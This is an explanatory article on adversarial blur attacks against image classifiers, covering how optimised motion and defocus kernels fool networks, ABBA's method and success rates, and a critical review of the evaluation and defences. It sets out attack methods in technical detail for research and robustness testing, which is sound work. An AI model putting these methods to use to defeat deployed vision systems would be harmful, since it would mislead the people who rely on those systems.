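# Adversarial motion blur and defocus blur: attacks that optimise blur kernels, motion paths and focus, and training against them

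## What are motion blur and defocus blur, and when is a blur adversarial?

Motion blur is the smearing in a photograph when the camera or the subject moves while the shutter is open. Defocus blur is the softness of anything nearer or farther than the distance the camera is focused on. Both are common and lower the accuracy of image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A blur is adversarial when somebody chooses its parameters, such as the direction and length of a smear or which parts of the scene go soft, to make a particular classifier fail.

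In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation could produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong (NIST, 2025). Most of the attacks that followed added faint noise to the picture. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) objected that such noise hardly ever occurs in the physical world, whereas motion blur occurs all the time. They built an attack that uses motion blur and named it ABBA.

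### From exposure to kernel

A camera sensor collects light for as long as the shutter is open. *DeblurNVS* (2026), a paper on reconstructing scenes from blurred photographs, writes the result as an average over time:

$$I^{\text{blur}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T} I^{\text{sharp}}(t)\,dt$$

Here $T$ is the exposure time and $I^{\text{sharp}}(t)$ is the picture that an instantaneous exposure would have captured at time $t$. Averaging these pictures leaves a still scene unchanged but smears anything that moves across the positions it occupied. A longer exposure captures more movement, so the blur builds up. *BlurDM* (2025), a deblurring method, starts from this observation. *DeblurNVS* imitates the process in software by averaging 5, 7, 9 or 11 neighbouring frames of a video.

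If a camera slides sideways at a steady speed so that a single bright point crosses five pixels during the exposure, each pixel receives a fifth of the point's light, and the point becomes a streak. The blur kernel, also called the point spread function, is the pattern into which one point spreads. For steady motion in a straight line, the streak's length and angle determine the kernel. *A survey on facial image deblurring* (2023) gives this model but notes that actual motion blur is more complicated.

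Uneven speed complicates motion blur. *Pixel-Wise Motion Deblurring of Thermal Videos* (2020) describes the kernel as a record of how much of the exposure a pixel spent on each scene point, so the slow parts of a movement weigh more than the fast ones. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a camera oscillates about 866 times within one exposure. The image moves slowly near the two turning points and quickly through the middle, so the weights along the streak form a U.

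Defocus blur can occur without any movement. A lens focuses the light from a scene point at a distance behind the lens that depends on how far away the point is. If the sensor is in front of or behind that focus, it cuts through a cone of light and records a disc, called the circle of confusion. In their survey *Deep Image Deblurring*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) give the usual model of the kernel, which has a constant weight of $1/(\pi r^2)$ inside a circle of radius $r$ and zero outside. On a pixel grid, a disc of radius 2 covers 13 pixels, so each gets a weight of 1/13. The radius changes with the distance of the scene point, so a photograph of a deep scene contains discs of many sizes. A disc softens edges in every direction, whereas a motion streak leaves lines parallel to it almost intact.

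### Convolution, and two rows of pixels

Applying one kernel at every pixel of an image is a convolution. For a single row of pixels $x$ and kernel weights $k$, the output is

$$y_i = \sum_j k_j\, x_{i-j}, \qquad k_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j k_j = 1.$$

For a whole picture, the sum runs over rows and columns. The two conditions on the weights make the operation a blur. Because the weights sum to 1, a flat grey area stays the same grey and the picture's overall brightness doesn't change. Without this condition, an attacker could succeed just by dimming the image. Because the weights are also never negative, no output pixel can be darker than the darkest input pixel under the kernel or brighter than the brightest. Kernels with negative weights can sharpen a picture or pick out its edges, but no camera exposure produces them.

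The row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 has a sharp edge between black and white. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours changes the third pixel to (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3 and the fourth to (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. If the row continues with the same values at both ends, the output is 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 9. The edge is in the same place, but the values now rise from 0 to 9 in three steps of 3.

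The repeating row 9, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 fares much worse. Any three adjacent pixels contain exactly one 9, so every output pixel is 3 and the stripes have gone completely. One might expect a wider average to do at least as much harm. It doesn't:

| Width of the average | Output, repeating |
|---|---|
| 1 (no blur) | 9, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 5 | 1.8, 3.6, 3.6 |
| 7 | 3.9, 2.6, 2.6 |

At width 5 the stripes reappear with light and dark swapped, and at width 7 they return to their original positions, fainter than before. A kernel of one length can therefore erase a texture that a longer kernel would leave visible. Direction also matters, since a horizontal blur can erase vertical stripes but barely changes horizontal ones. If a classifier relies on a texture to separate two categories, someone who can choose the blur's length and angle has more ways to mislead it than someone who can only make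 the picture blurrier.

A single convolution describes the blur in a photograph only when the blur is the same everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it often isn't. Camera shake blurs the static background, whereas a fast object in front of a steady camera is blurred while the background stays sharp. Many pictures have both kinds of blur, or a moving object that is also out of focus. *Parametric Object Motion from Blur* (2016) handles such cases by giving each pixel its own kernel, computed from the object's motion at that pixel.

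### Choosing the blur to raise the loss

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, a paper on defending classifiers, state the attacker's problem in a form that covers blur, noise and other changes:

$$\max_{\varepsilon \in \Omega}\; \mathcal{L}\big(c(f(x,\varepsilon)),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $c$ is the classifier. The function $f$ alters the picture according to parameters $\varepsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$, which training minimises, grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker chooses $\varepsilon$ from the set $\Omega$, which is supposed to contain only parameters that preserve the picture's content. For a blur, $f$ convolves $x$ with the kernel $\varepsilon$, and $\Omega$ might contain every 15 by 15 pixel kernel whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Convolution is differentiable, so an attacker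 who has the classifier's gradients can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the kernel weights and adjust the weights step by step.

Setting $f(x,\varepsilon) = x + \varepsilon$ gives the usual noise attack, in which $\Omega$ contains all noise patterns below some size. Noise and blur attacks differ a good deal in what the attacker can do. With noise, the attacker sets 150,528 numbers on a 224 by 224 colour picture, one for each colour value of each pixel. With a single 15 by 15 blur kernel, the attacker sets 225 numbers, of which only 224 are free because their sum is fixed. Noise can also add a pattern where there was none, whereas a blur can only mix what is already in the picture and so barely changes a clear sky.

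The maximum separates adversarial from random blur. Both may draw on the same $\Omega$, but a random blur is chosen from it without regard to the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) similarly distinguishes corruption robustness, a classifier's average accuracy over the disturbances it is likely to meet, from adversarial robustness, its accuracy under the worst disturbance within a budget. A classifier can do well on average and badly in the worst case. A study of adversarial blur should also test random blurs of the same size, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the damage comes from the optimisation and how much from the loss of detail that any blur causes.

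Usage is looser than this. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls Gaussian, median and bilateral blurs "blur attacks", although the experimenters set the blur strength in advance and did not search against the model. Real attackers may not search either. NIST reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

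### Why pixel differences are a poor ruler

Noise attacks need a limit on the size of the noise, usually a norm of the difference between the original and altered pictures. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These norms can also be computed for a blur, but using them to measure blur causes problems, as the table below shows. In it, the same three-pixel average acts on four different rows of six pixels, and the last line shifts the edge by one pixel without blurring it.

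| Row and change | Largest change | $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Flat row, blurred | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, blurred | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, blurred | 3 | 4.2 |
| 9, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, blurred | 6 | 10.4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, shifted | 9 | 9 |

The norm mostly measures the contrast of the picture. Blurring removes the faint stripes in the second line as completely as the strong ones in the fourth, but the $L_2$ norm of the change is about a ninth as large. Shifting the edge leaves it perfectly sharp, yet produces twice as large a norm as blurring it.

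Blur can produce a large or a small norm depending on the picture, which reconciles two statements that seem to contradict each other. Nan and colleagues warn that a non-additive change such as blur may produce a difference with a norm so large that pictures of several categories lie within that distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, cite blur as a well-known example of a large perceptual change with a small $L_2$ norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes a similar complaint about other changes, noting that a slight rotation or shift, which people can hardly see, produces a large norm, and that removing a few important edges can change what people perceive with only a small norm.

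There is no agreed replacement for pixel norms. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements of similarity and found that distances computed from the internal features of trained networks agreed with people far better than older measures did. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which neither pixel norms nor norms of a network's internal representation matched the point at which people just notice a difference. These findings are compatible, since a measure can improve on the older ones and still miss that point. Blur attacks therefore usually limit the blur itself, by the size of the kernel or the length of the movement, and such a limit can't be converted into a noise budget.

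### What the attacker controls

The most restricted choice is one kernel for the whole image. Nan and colleagues formulate blur this way, which suits a camera that shifts in front of a distant scene. *Almost for Free* (2026) also optimises a single convolution filter, but it optimises one for a whole dataset and doesn't restrict the search to blurs.

If each pixel has its own 15 by 15 kernel, the attacker has about 11 million weights to set for the 224 by 224 picture. Guo and colleagues define this version formally, and observe that disc-shaped kernels turn it into defocus blur and Gaussian kernels into Gaussian blur. The definition doesn't require neighbouring kernels to be similar, as real movement almost always makes them, so the optimiser may produce a pattern that no camera could record.

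The attacker can instead control the motion, as in ABBA, by separating the main object from the background and choosing a horizontal and a vertical shift for each. The only parameters are these four numbers and the weights given to successive moments of the exposure, and the blur stays consistent within each region.

To make defocus blur adversarial, an attacker can change the focus distance or the depth map, which records how far away the scene is at each pixel. The focus distance is a single number, and changing it affects the whole scene according to the rules of optics. The depth map gives the attacker one number to change per pixel. *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021) alters the depth map. Its attack is called AdvBokeh, after the photographers' word for the soft background of a portrait. An altered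 depth map can describe a scene that does not exist, so this attack applies more to rendering software than to a lens.

### Terms for measuring attacks and defences

A white-box attack uses the target model's own gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, as an attack with full knowledge of the system, and says such attacks are worth studying because they test a model against the worst case. Transferability is how often an adversarial image made against one model also fools another. It matters to attackers who cannot access the target model's gradients.

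The success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. This includes images the model would have got wrong without the attack, unless the experimenters remove them first. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified 23.9% of the clean images in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, so an attack that changed nothing would have a 23.9% success rate on those images.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the original images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on images attacked within a stated set of allowed changes. If the attack's optimiser misses the worst blur in the set, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

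Adversarial training generates attacks against the current model throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. NIST counts it among the most promising defences and lists lower accuracy as a drawback. Adversarial augmentation generates attacked images once, before training, and adds them to the training data. It is weaker because the images do not change as the model learns to classify them correctly.

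ImageNet-C, introduced by Hendrycks and Dietterich, is the usual test for non-adversarial image corruption. It takes the validation images of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption at five strengths. Four of the kinds are blurs: defocus, motion, zoom (the camera moving quickly towards the subject) and frosted glass. A model's score for each kind is its total error across the five strengths divided by that of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 scored 75% on defocus blur and 78% on motion blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how models handle corruptions they haven't seen before.

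The blur in ImageNet-C is also simpler than the blur in photographs. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that ImageNet-C's motion kernels are all straight lines. A shaking hand moves the camera along a path that bends and doubles back. A better score on ImageNet-C motion blur is therefore evidence that a model handles straight synthetic blur better, but testing whether the gain carries over to real blur requires photographs from a moving camera.

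## How does an attacker find a motion blur that fools a classifier?

An attacker searching for an adversarial motion blur has to decide how much freedom to give the optimiser. More freedom produces stronger attacks, but they don't look like real photographs, whereas a tightly constrained attack is weaker but might pass for the blur of a moving subject. *ABBA* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of *Watch out!*, starts with ABBA-pixel, which optimises a separate kernel for every pixel. It then constrains the kernels so that the result resembles an object moving in front of a moving background. ABBA without a suffix refers to this restricted attack.

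### A separate kernel for every pixel

ABBA-pixel replaces each pixel $p$ by a weighted average of the pixels $q$ in its neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(p)$:

$$X^{\text{adv}}_p = \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} k_{pq}\, X_q, \qquad \sum_q k_{pq} = 1.$$

The attacker looks for the set of kernels $\mathcal{K}$ that makes the loss $J$ on the correct label $y$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\mathcal{K}}\; J(X^{\text{adv}}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{k}_p\|_0 \le \epsilon, \quad \max(\mathbf{k}_p) = k_{pp}.$$

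Here $\|\mathbf{k}_p\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights in a kernel, so at most $\epsilon$ pixels contribute to each output pixel. The weights usually come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The last condition requires each pixel's own weight to be the largest in its kernel. Without it, the optimiser could put all of a pixel's weight on another pixel, which would rearrange the picture instead of blurring it.

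Even with these conditions, separate kernels can produce patterns that no ordinary blur can. Any single non-negative kernel turns the earlier row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 into one that climbs from 0 to 9 without falling. With separate kernels, suppose each pixel keeps half its weight and the attacker can give the other half to any pixel up to two places away. The attacker pairs the second pixel with the fourth and the fifth with the third, and pairs the rest with pixels of equal brightness. The output is 0, 4.5, 0, 9, 4.5, 9, which is closer to speckle than to blur. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs, where independently tuned kernels left an easily visible, noise-like pattern.

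### Tying the kernels to a moving object

To remove the speckle, they assume that the picture has one main object and that the object and the background each move as a block. The attack then runs as follows.

1. PoolNet, a network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture, produces a mask $S$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
2. The mask splits the picture into an object layer and a background layer.
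3. The object layer gets a shift $\theta_o$ and the background layer a shift $\theta_b$. Each shift has a horizontal and a vertical part.
4. The attack divides both shifts into $N$ equal sub-motions. For each $i$ from 1 to $N$, it moves the object by $i$ steps of $\Delta\theta_o$ and the background by $i$ steps of $\Delta\theta_b$, then adds the layers to make one picture.
5. A weighted average of these $N$ pictures gives the blurred image. All pixels in the object region share one set of weights, and all pixels in the background share another.
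6. The attack runs the blurred image through the classifier, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and the shifts, changes both to raise the loss, and returns to step 4.

In symbols, the blurred image is

$$X^{\text{adv}}_p = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_{p,i}\left(X_p^{S,\,i\Delta\theta_o} + X_p^{1-S,\,i\Delta\theta_b}\right),$$

where the superscripts name the layer and how far it has moved. The attacker maximises $J(X^{\text{adv}}, y)$ over the kernels and both shifts. The two conditions on the kernels from ABBA-pixel still hold, and there are two more:

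$$\mathbf{k}_p = \mathbf{k}_q \ \text{ if } S(p) = S(q), \qquad \|\theta_o\|_\infty \le \epsilon_\theta, \quad \|\theta_b\|_\infty \le \epsilon_\theta.$$

The equality removes the speckle, because neighbouring pixels in the same region must be blurred in the same way. It also greatly reduces the number of values to search for. With 15 weights for each of the two regions and four shift components, ABBA has 34 values to set. On a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for the Inception networks in the experiments, ABBA-pixel has about 1.3 million, even if each kernel has only 15 non-zero weights.

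Step 6 needs a gradient with respect to the shifts, and shifting a picture by whole pixels doesn't provide a useful one. The attack therefore uses a spatial transformer, an operation that can shift a picture by fractions of a pixel by interpolating pixel values. A small change in the shift then produces a small change in the picture, which gives the optimiser a gradient it can use.

The search starts with both shifts at zero, so all $N$ copies are identical to the original picture, and moving weight from one to another changes nothing until the shifts grow. For the updates, Guo and colleagues borrow MI-FGSM, a noise attack that keeps a running total of past gradients and moves every parameter by a fixed step in the direction of the total's sign. They run it for ten iterations. The published step sizes are 0.04 for the kernels and 1.5 for the shifts, but these are probably swapped, because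 ten steps of 0.04 add up to 0.4, the limit on the shifts in the main experiments, and ten steps of 1.5 add up to 15, the limit on the kernels.

### A classifier with three positions

An invented example shows the effect of the weights. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score that is linear in the pixels, and answers correctly whenever that score is above zero. An object appears at three positions during the exposure. A sharp picture of it scores +3 at the first position, +1 at the second and −3.5 at the third. Because the score is linear, a weighted average of the three pictures scores the weighted average of their scores, with the same weights.

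With equal weights, as in a steady movement, the score is (3 + 1 − 3.5)/3, or about +0.17, and the classifier is barely right. With weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the object travels the same distance, but the score is (3 − 3.5)/2 = −0.25 and the classifier is wrong.

These weights are the worst for the classifier that ABBA's conditions permit here. No position can have more weight than the starting one, so the last position can get at most half, and any weight on the middle position would help the classifier. Without this condition, the attacker would put all the weight on the last position, for a score of −3.5, but the resulting picture would be sharp, with the object moved rather than blurred.

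Choosing weights at random would rarely produce this blur, because only about 2% of the permitted weightings, sampled uniformly, push the score below zero. An experimenter who tried a few random blurs of this length would conclude that the classifier handles them well, which is true on average.

A real network is not linear, so the score of a blend can differ from the blend of the scores. ABBA therefore needs repeated gradient steps, whereas the example needs only arithmetic. The optimiser may also get stuck at a blur that is harmful but not the worst possible.

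### Reading the weights as time

Each weight can naturally be interpreted as the share of the exposure that the object spent at one position, although Guo and colleagues don't propose this. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 then describe an object that rested at the first position for half the exposure, jumped to the last, and rested there for the other half.

The supplement to the ABBA paper describes the motion as uniform, with the object and background each moving at a fixed speed during the short exposure. This doesn't fit the optimised weights. If each weight represents the time spent at a position, an object moving at a fixed speed would have equal weights at equally spaced positions, so the unequal weights that ABBA finds imply changes of speed.

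Some changes of speed are easy to produce. A vibrating camera, for example, gives a U-shaped kernel much like 0.5, 0, 0.5. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* builds this kernel by sampling the vibration at ten evenly spaced moments and averaging the shifted images with equal weights. ABBA produces the same kind of kernel by giving unequal weights to evenly spaced positions.

Other weightings are less physically plausible. ABBA doesn't require neighbouring weights along the path to be similar, so it could return weights that alternate between large and zero. To match them, an object would have to stop and start several times in a fraction of a second. ABBA-pixel's weights can't be interpreted as time spent at each position, because each pixel would need its own timing.

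### Gaps and overlaps at the object's edge

Adding two shifted layers creates errors where they meet. The background layer has a hole where the object used to be, because the original photograph doesn't show what was behind the object. At the leading edge, the object overlaps background that is still in the sum, so their brightnesses add up.

In the rows below, the object is the pair of nines and the background has brightness 4. The object moves one pixel to the right and the background stays still.

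| Row | Pixels |
|---|---|
| Original | 4, 4, 9, 9, 4, 4 |
| Object moved, layers added by the formula | 4, 4, 0, 9, 13, 4 |
| Object moved in a real scene | 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 4 |
| Original and formula averaged | 4, 4, 4.5, 9, 8.5, 4 |
| Original and real scene averaged | 4, 4, 6.5, 9, 6.5, 4 |

A real exposure softens both edges of the object equally, but the formula makes the trailing edge too dark and the leading edge nearly as bright as the object. It also creates a value of 13, which is brighter than anything in the original and so impossible in a true blur. Nothing stops an optimiser that raises the loss from producing such fringes if they confuse the classifier.

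An implementation can fill the hole or cap the overlap, but the formula includes neither step. Guo and colleagues released code that combines PoolNet and a spatial transformer with their modified version of a gradient attack from foolbox, a library of attacks on classifiers.

ABBA-image, a variant from the same paper, gives the object and the background the same shifts and weights, so no gap can open between them to create fringes. It fooled its source network, Inception-v3, on 62.4% of images, against 65.6% for ABBA. ABBA can also choose equal shifts, so a version of it without fringes should do at least about as well as ABBA-image. Fringes therefore account for at most about three points of ABBA's success rate on Inception-v3. On the three other source networks, ABBA led by six to eight points, but the comparison doesn't show whether that lead came from fringes or from the freedom to move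 the object and background separately.

### Success rates on the source network

The main experiment uses the images from the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial-attack competition, which have ImageNet categories. Guo and colleagues made all the adversarial images using Inception-v3's gradients, then tested the same images on Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception. The kernel limit $\epsilon$ was 15 and the shift limit $\epsilon_\theta$ was 0.4. The table gives success rates in per cent. Only the Inception-v3 column shows white-box results.

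| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 30.0 | 16.8 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| ABBA, object only | 21.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| ABBA, background only | 30.9 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| ABBA-image | 62.4 | 29.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| ABBA | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| ABBA-pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 71.2 |
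| MI-FGSM (noise) | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| DIM (noise) | 98.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |

DIM is a version of MI-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step, so that the noise does not depend too closely on one network.

Blurring only the object or only the background is a much weaker attack than blurring the whole image, and blurring the background does more harm than blurring the object. Gaussian blur shows the same pattern, with 13.6% for the object and 18.8% for the background. The published figures don't control for area, so if backgrounds are usually larger than objects, some of the difference may come from blurring more of the picture.

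ABBA's results were lower on Inception-v3 than on the other three source networks. Using those three networks' gradients, Guo and colleagues achieved white-box success rates of 74.9% on Inception-v4, 71.6% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 73.1% on Xception. All four networks come from papers published in 2016 and 2017, so these rates are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on newer classifiers.

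The success rates depend heavily on the two limits. Gradually raising them to about 50 non-zero weights and a shift limit of 1 brought the highest white-box success rate to 94.8%, but the images looked worse as the limits rose. The experimenters chose 15 non-zero weights and a shift limit of 0.4 after looking at many images. This is sensible, but it means the headline figure of 65.6% depends partly on their visual judgement.

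By the preprint's definition, a limit of 0.4 allows a large shift: 40% of the picture's width, or about 120 pixels out of 299. If the optimiser used all of that with only 15 copies, the copies would lie about eight pixels apart, and a viewer would see a row of separate, faint images.

The limit on the shift applies separately to its horizontal and vertical parts, so a diagonal movement can be about 1.4 times as long as a horizontal one. When Guo and colleagues tested different fixed directions of movement, success peaked at around 45 degrees. They attributed this to the limit, so the peak is not evidence that classifiers are especially vulnerable to diagonal blur.

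They also attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that has its own spatial transformer, to test whether a network that can shift its input would resist an attack made of shifts. It did not, and the attack's success rate again rose with both limits.

### How much of the damage comes from the optimisation?

The comparison between ABBA's 65.6% and the 34.7% for Gaussian blur and 30.0% for defocus blur doesn't hold the amount of blur constant. Guo and colleagues set all three to 15 and call this fair, but 15 is the standard deviation for Gaussian blur, the kernel size for defocus blur, and the number of non-zero weights for ABBA, where a separate limit controls how far the light spreads.

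The Gaussian baseline must also adapt something to the network the attacker starts from (the source), most likely the strength of the blur. Inception-v4 misclassified 22.7% of the Gaussian-blurred images when the source was Inception-v3 and 11.8% when it was Inception-ResNet-v2. If the blur didn't depend on the source, the images would have been the same in both cases, and Inception-v4 would have made the same errors.

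Guo and colleagues' deblurring experiment includes a better control, which they call NormalBlur. It is ABBA with all its weights fixed at $1/N$, so the attack can still choose the shifts but not the time spent at each position.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormalBlur (shifts optimised, equal weights) | 36.4 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| ABBA (shifts and weights optimised) | 65.3 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

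Uneven weights add 29 points to ABBA's success rate on the source network and 10 to 12 on the others. Steady movement in the best direction the optimiser found did little better than Gaussian blur. Nearly half of ABBA's white-box success therefore depends on uneven weights. If the weights represent the time spent at each position, uneven weights mean uneven movement, which the paper's assumption of fixed speed rules out.

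NormalBlur still isn't random blur, because the attack chooses its shifts. The published tables don't include a test of random shifts with random weights under the same limits, so only the contribution of the weights is known. An attacker who plans to move a real camera, as Guo and colleagues also tried, would also want to know how much the shifts contribute.

### Transferability

ABBA's images fooled the three networks not used in the search 30–34% of the time. Running the search on the other networks widens the range to 30–44%. For ABBA-pixel, the range is 66–82%.

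The preprint's abstract claims much better transferability than noise attacks, but its tables don't support this for ordinary networks. Six of the seven noise attacks beat ABBA on all three of the other networks. DIM also beats ABBA-pixel on all three, though narrowly on Xception. The noise attacks ran at the default settings of their released code, and nobody can convert a noise budget into an equivalent blur limit, so changing either could change the ranking.

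In the supplement, Guo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. For each adversarial image, they searched for the smallest region in which the change was enough to lower the correct label's score, and repeated the search for all four networks. The regions were more similar across networks for ABBA than for MI-FGSM or its one-step predecessor, FGSM, and ABBA's images also transferred better. The similarity plausibly explains the better transfer, because an attack that damages the same evidence for every network should transfer. But the larger experiment in the main tables contradicts the result being explained, with MI-FGSM transferring to Inception-v4 at 47.1% and ABBA at 31.2%. The two comparisons may disagree because they used different implementations of the noise attacks.

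One attack, which keeps a fixed Gaussian kernel and searches for the region to blur, hardly transferred to other networks. On each of the four source networks it succeeded exactly as often as Gaussian blur, as expected if it started with the same blurred images and reduced the blur to the minimum that fooled that network. Images made to fool Inception-v3 fooled the other networks only 0.5% to 3.6% of the time. Reducing a blur to the minimum that fools one model removes most of its effect on others.

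### Networks that had trained on noise

The claim about transferability is better supported on defended networks. The clearest comparison is Inception-ResNet-v2, which the tables list in both its ordinary form and a version trained on adversarial noise. All the attacks below used Inception-v3 as their source network. TIDIM is DIM with an extra step that optimises the noise over shifted copies of the picture.

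| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| DIM (noise) | 67.8 | 13.0 |
| TIDIM (noise) | 69.2 | 37.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 18.4 | 19.3 |
| Defocus blur | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| ABBA | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| ABBA-pixel | 65.8 | 68.0 |

Training on noise cut DIM's success to a fifth but did nothing against blur. The defended network even misclassified more of ABBA's images than the ordinary one did. Two versions of Inception-v3 trained on noise misclassified 46.6% and 48.7% of ABBA's images. Against HGD, a network that denoises images before classification, ABBA succeeded on 31.0% of images, compared with 38.3% for TIDIM.

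Against the six defences of this kind, which also include one that randomly resizes its input and one that combines several networks, ABBA and TIDIM perform about equally. ABBA-pixel does much better than both, at 63% to 73%. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers working on defences have overlooked anything other than noise. Their results support this, although the defences' designers never claimed to stop blur.

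Errors on clean images may inflate these success rates, but only slightly, it seems, for these six defences. Defocus blur on the object alone fooled them between 2.7% and 5.2% of the time. If those rates include clean errors, the clean error rates are unlikely to exceed them, and subtracting five points from the other success rates wouldn't change the overall result.

Results on three more defences, which remove noise from a network's internal features or serve as the baseline for that method, are harder to interpret. Every noise attack scored between 39% and 47% on them, and the strongest and weakest were only one to two points apart on each defence. On HGD the same attacks ranged from 2.1% to 38.3%. The small spread on the three defences suggests that the noise had almost no effect and that these networks misclassified about two in five images anyway. If so, ABBA caused only about 20 to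 25 points of its 64% to 66% score.

That explanation doesn't fit the success rate of object-only defocus blur, which was about 11% on the same three networks. A network that misclassifies 40% of clean images can't misclassify only 11% of slightly blurred ones, unless the experimenters counted differently for different attacks. The results for the background-only version of ABBA are also suspicious, at about 44% on these three defences and around 1% on the other six. Clean accuracy for all nine networks on these images would settle the matter. Without it, the highest of ABBA's success rates against defended networks are the least trustworthy.

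### Do the pictures look natural?

ABBA-pixel is the strongest attack in the family, but its images look the least like real photographs. Guo and colleagues write that it changes the picture obviously and looks unnatural, and they prefer ABBA as a compromise. ABBA's white-box success rate is about 24 points lower than ABBA-pixel's, and its success rate on other ordinary networks is lower by half or more.

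They measured naturalness with BRISQUE, an automatic score that compares a picture's statistics with those of natural scenes and doesn't need the original picture. Lower scores are better. They avoided pixel norms because a blur moves content around. For each attack, they varied the settings to get success rates from low to high, then averaged BRISQUE over the images that fooled the network.

On the source network, the other attacks' BRISQUE scores worsened as their success rates rose, while ABBA's stayed low. Guo and colleagues report that when the images had to fool other networks, ABBA and the two best noise attacks scored about the same at low success rates, and the noise attacks scored better at higher ones. Yet in the supplement they describe the pattern left by TIDIM, one of those two noise attacks, as obviously unreal. If they are right, BRISQUE scores don't reflect a flaw that people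 see at once.

BRISQUE also doesn't measure whether a person could still name the object. The allowed blurs are supposed to preserve the picture's content, but limiting the shift to 40% of the picture's width doesn't guarantee that they do. A classifier's error is not interesting if no person could recognise the picture either. Researchers could test this by asking a group of people to label ABBA images from the list of labels and to say which ones look like ordinary photographs.

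The example pictures suggest that some of these blurs would pass as ordinary blur. Guo and colleagues compare ABBA's images with blurred pictures from a data set for training deblurring software, and judge both to look realistic. Unlike faint noise, though, ABBA's blur is visible to anyone who looks at the image, so the attack works only if the blur raises no suspicion. That is more likely for a traffic camera than for a passport photograph.

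### Later attacks that optimise a kernel

In 2025, Nan and colleagues tested their defence with a much smaller search, over the weights of a single 5 by 5 kernel that blurs the whole picture. Each of the 25 weights starts at 0.04, and the attack may change it by up to 0.025. They optimised the weights with APGD, a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, on 512 images from each of two collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of everyday object, the attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 96.68% to 9.57%. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, it reduced another classifier's accuracy from 95.11% to 57.42%.

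The drop on CIFAR-10 is larger than ABBA's white-box success on any of its four source networks at the main settings, but the search doesn't cause all of it. The images are 32 pixels wide, so the uniform kernel already averages over almost a sixth of the width before optimisation starts. The tables compare the attacked images with sharp ones and don't report results for the uniform blur alone.

This attack also can't produce a motion streak, only a slightly uneven square blur. No weight can fall below 0.015, so all 25 positions always contribute. If the weights sum to 1, a single row of the kernel can hold at most 32.5% of the total, up from 20% in the uniform kernel. Taken literally, though, the stated limit allows sums from 0.375 to 1.625, so unless the implementation rescales the weights, the attack can darken or brighten the picture as well as blur it.

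*Almost for Free*, from May 2026, optimised a single filter, which may have negative weights, on up to 3,000 pictures and tested it on 5,000 others. It fixed the size of the change at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, a measure based on the squared pixel difference, in which lower values mean a larger change. A filter learned from only 100 pictures changed the VGG-13 network's answer on 56% of the test images, compared with 27% for a standard edge-detection filter. These figures count every changed answer, including those that were already wrong.

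Negative weights let a filter change an image in ways that blur can't. At a weaker setting of 30 decibels, ResNet-50 labelled 39% of the images that fooled it as "window screen", one of its thousand categories, presumably because the filter had covered them in a fine mesh.

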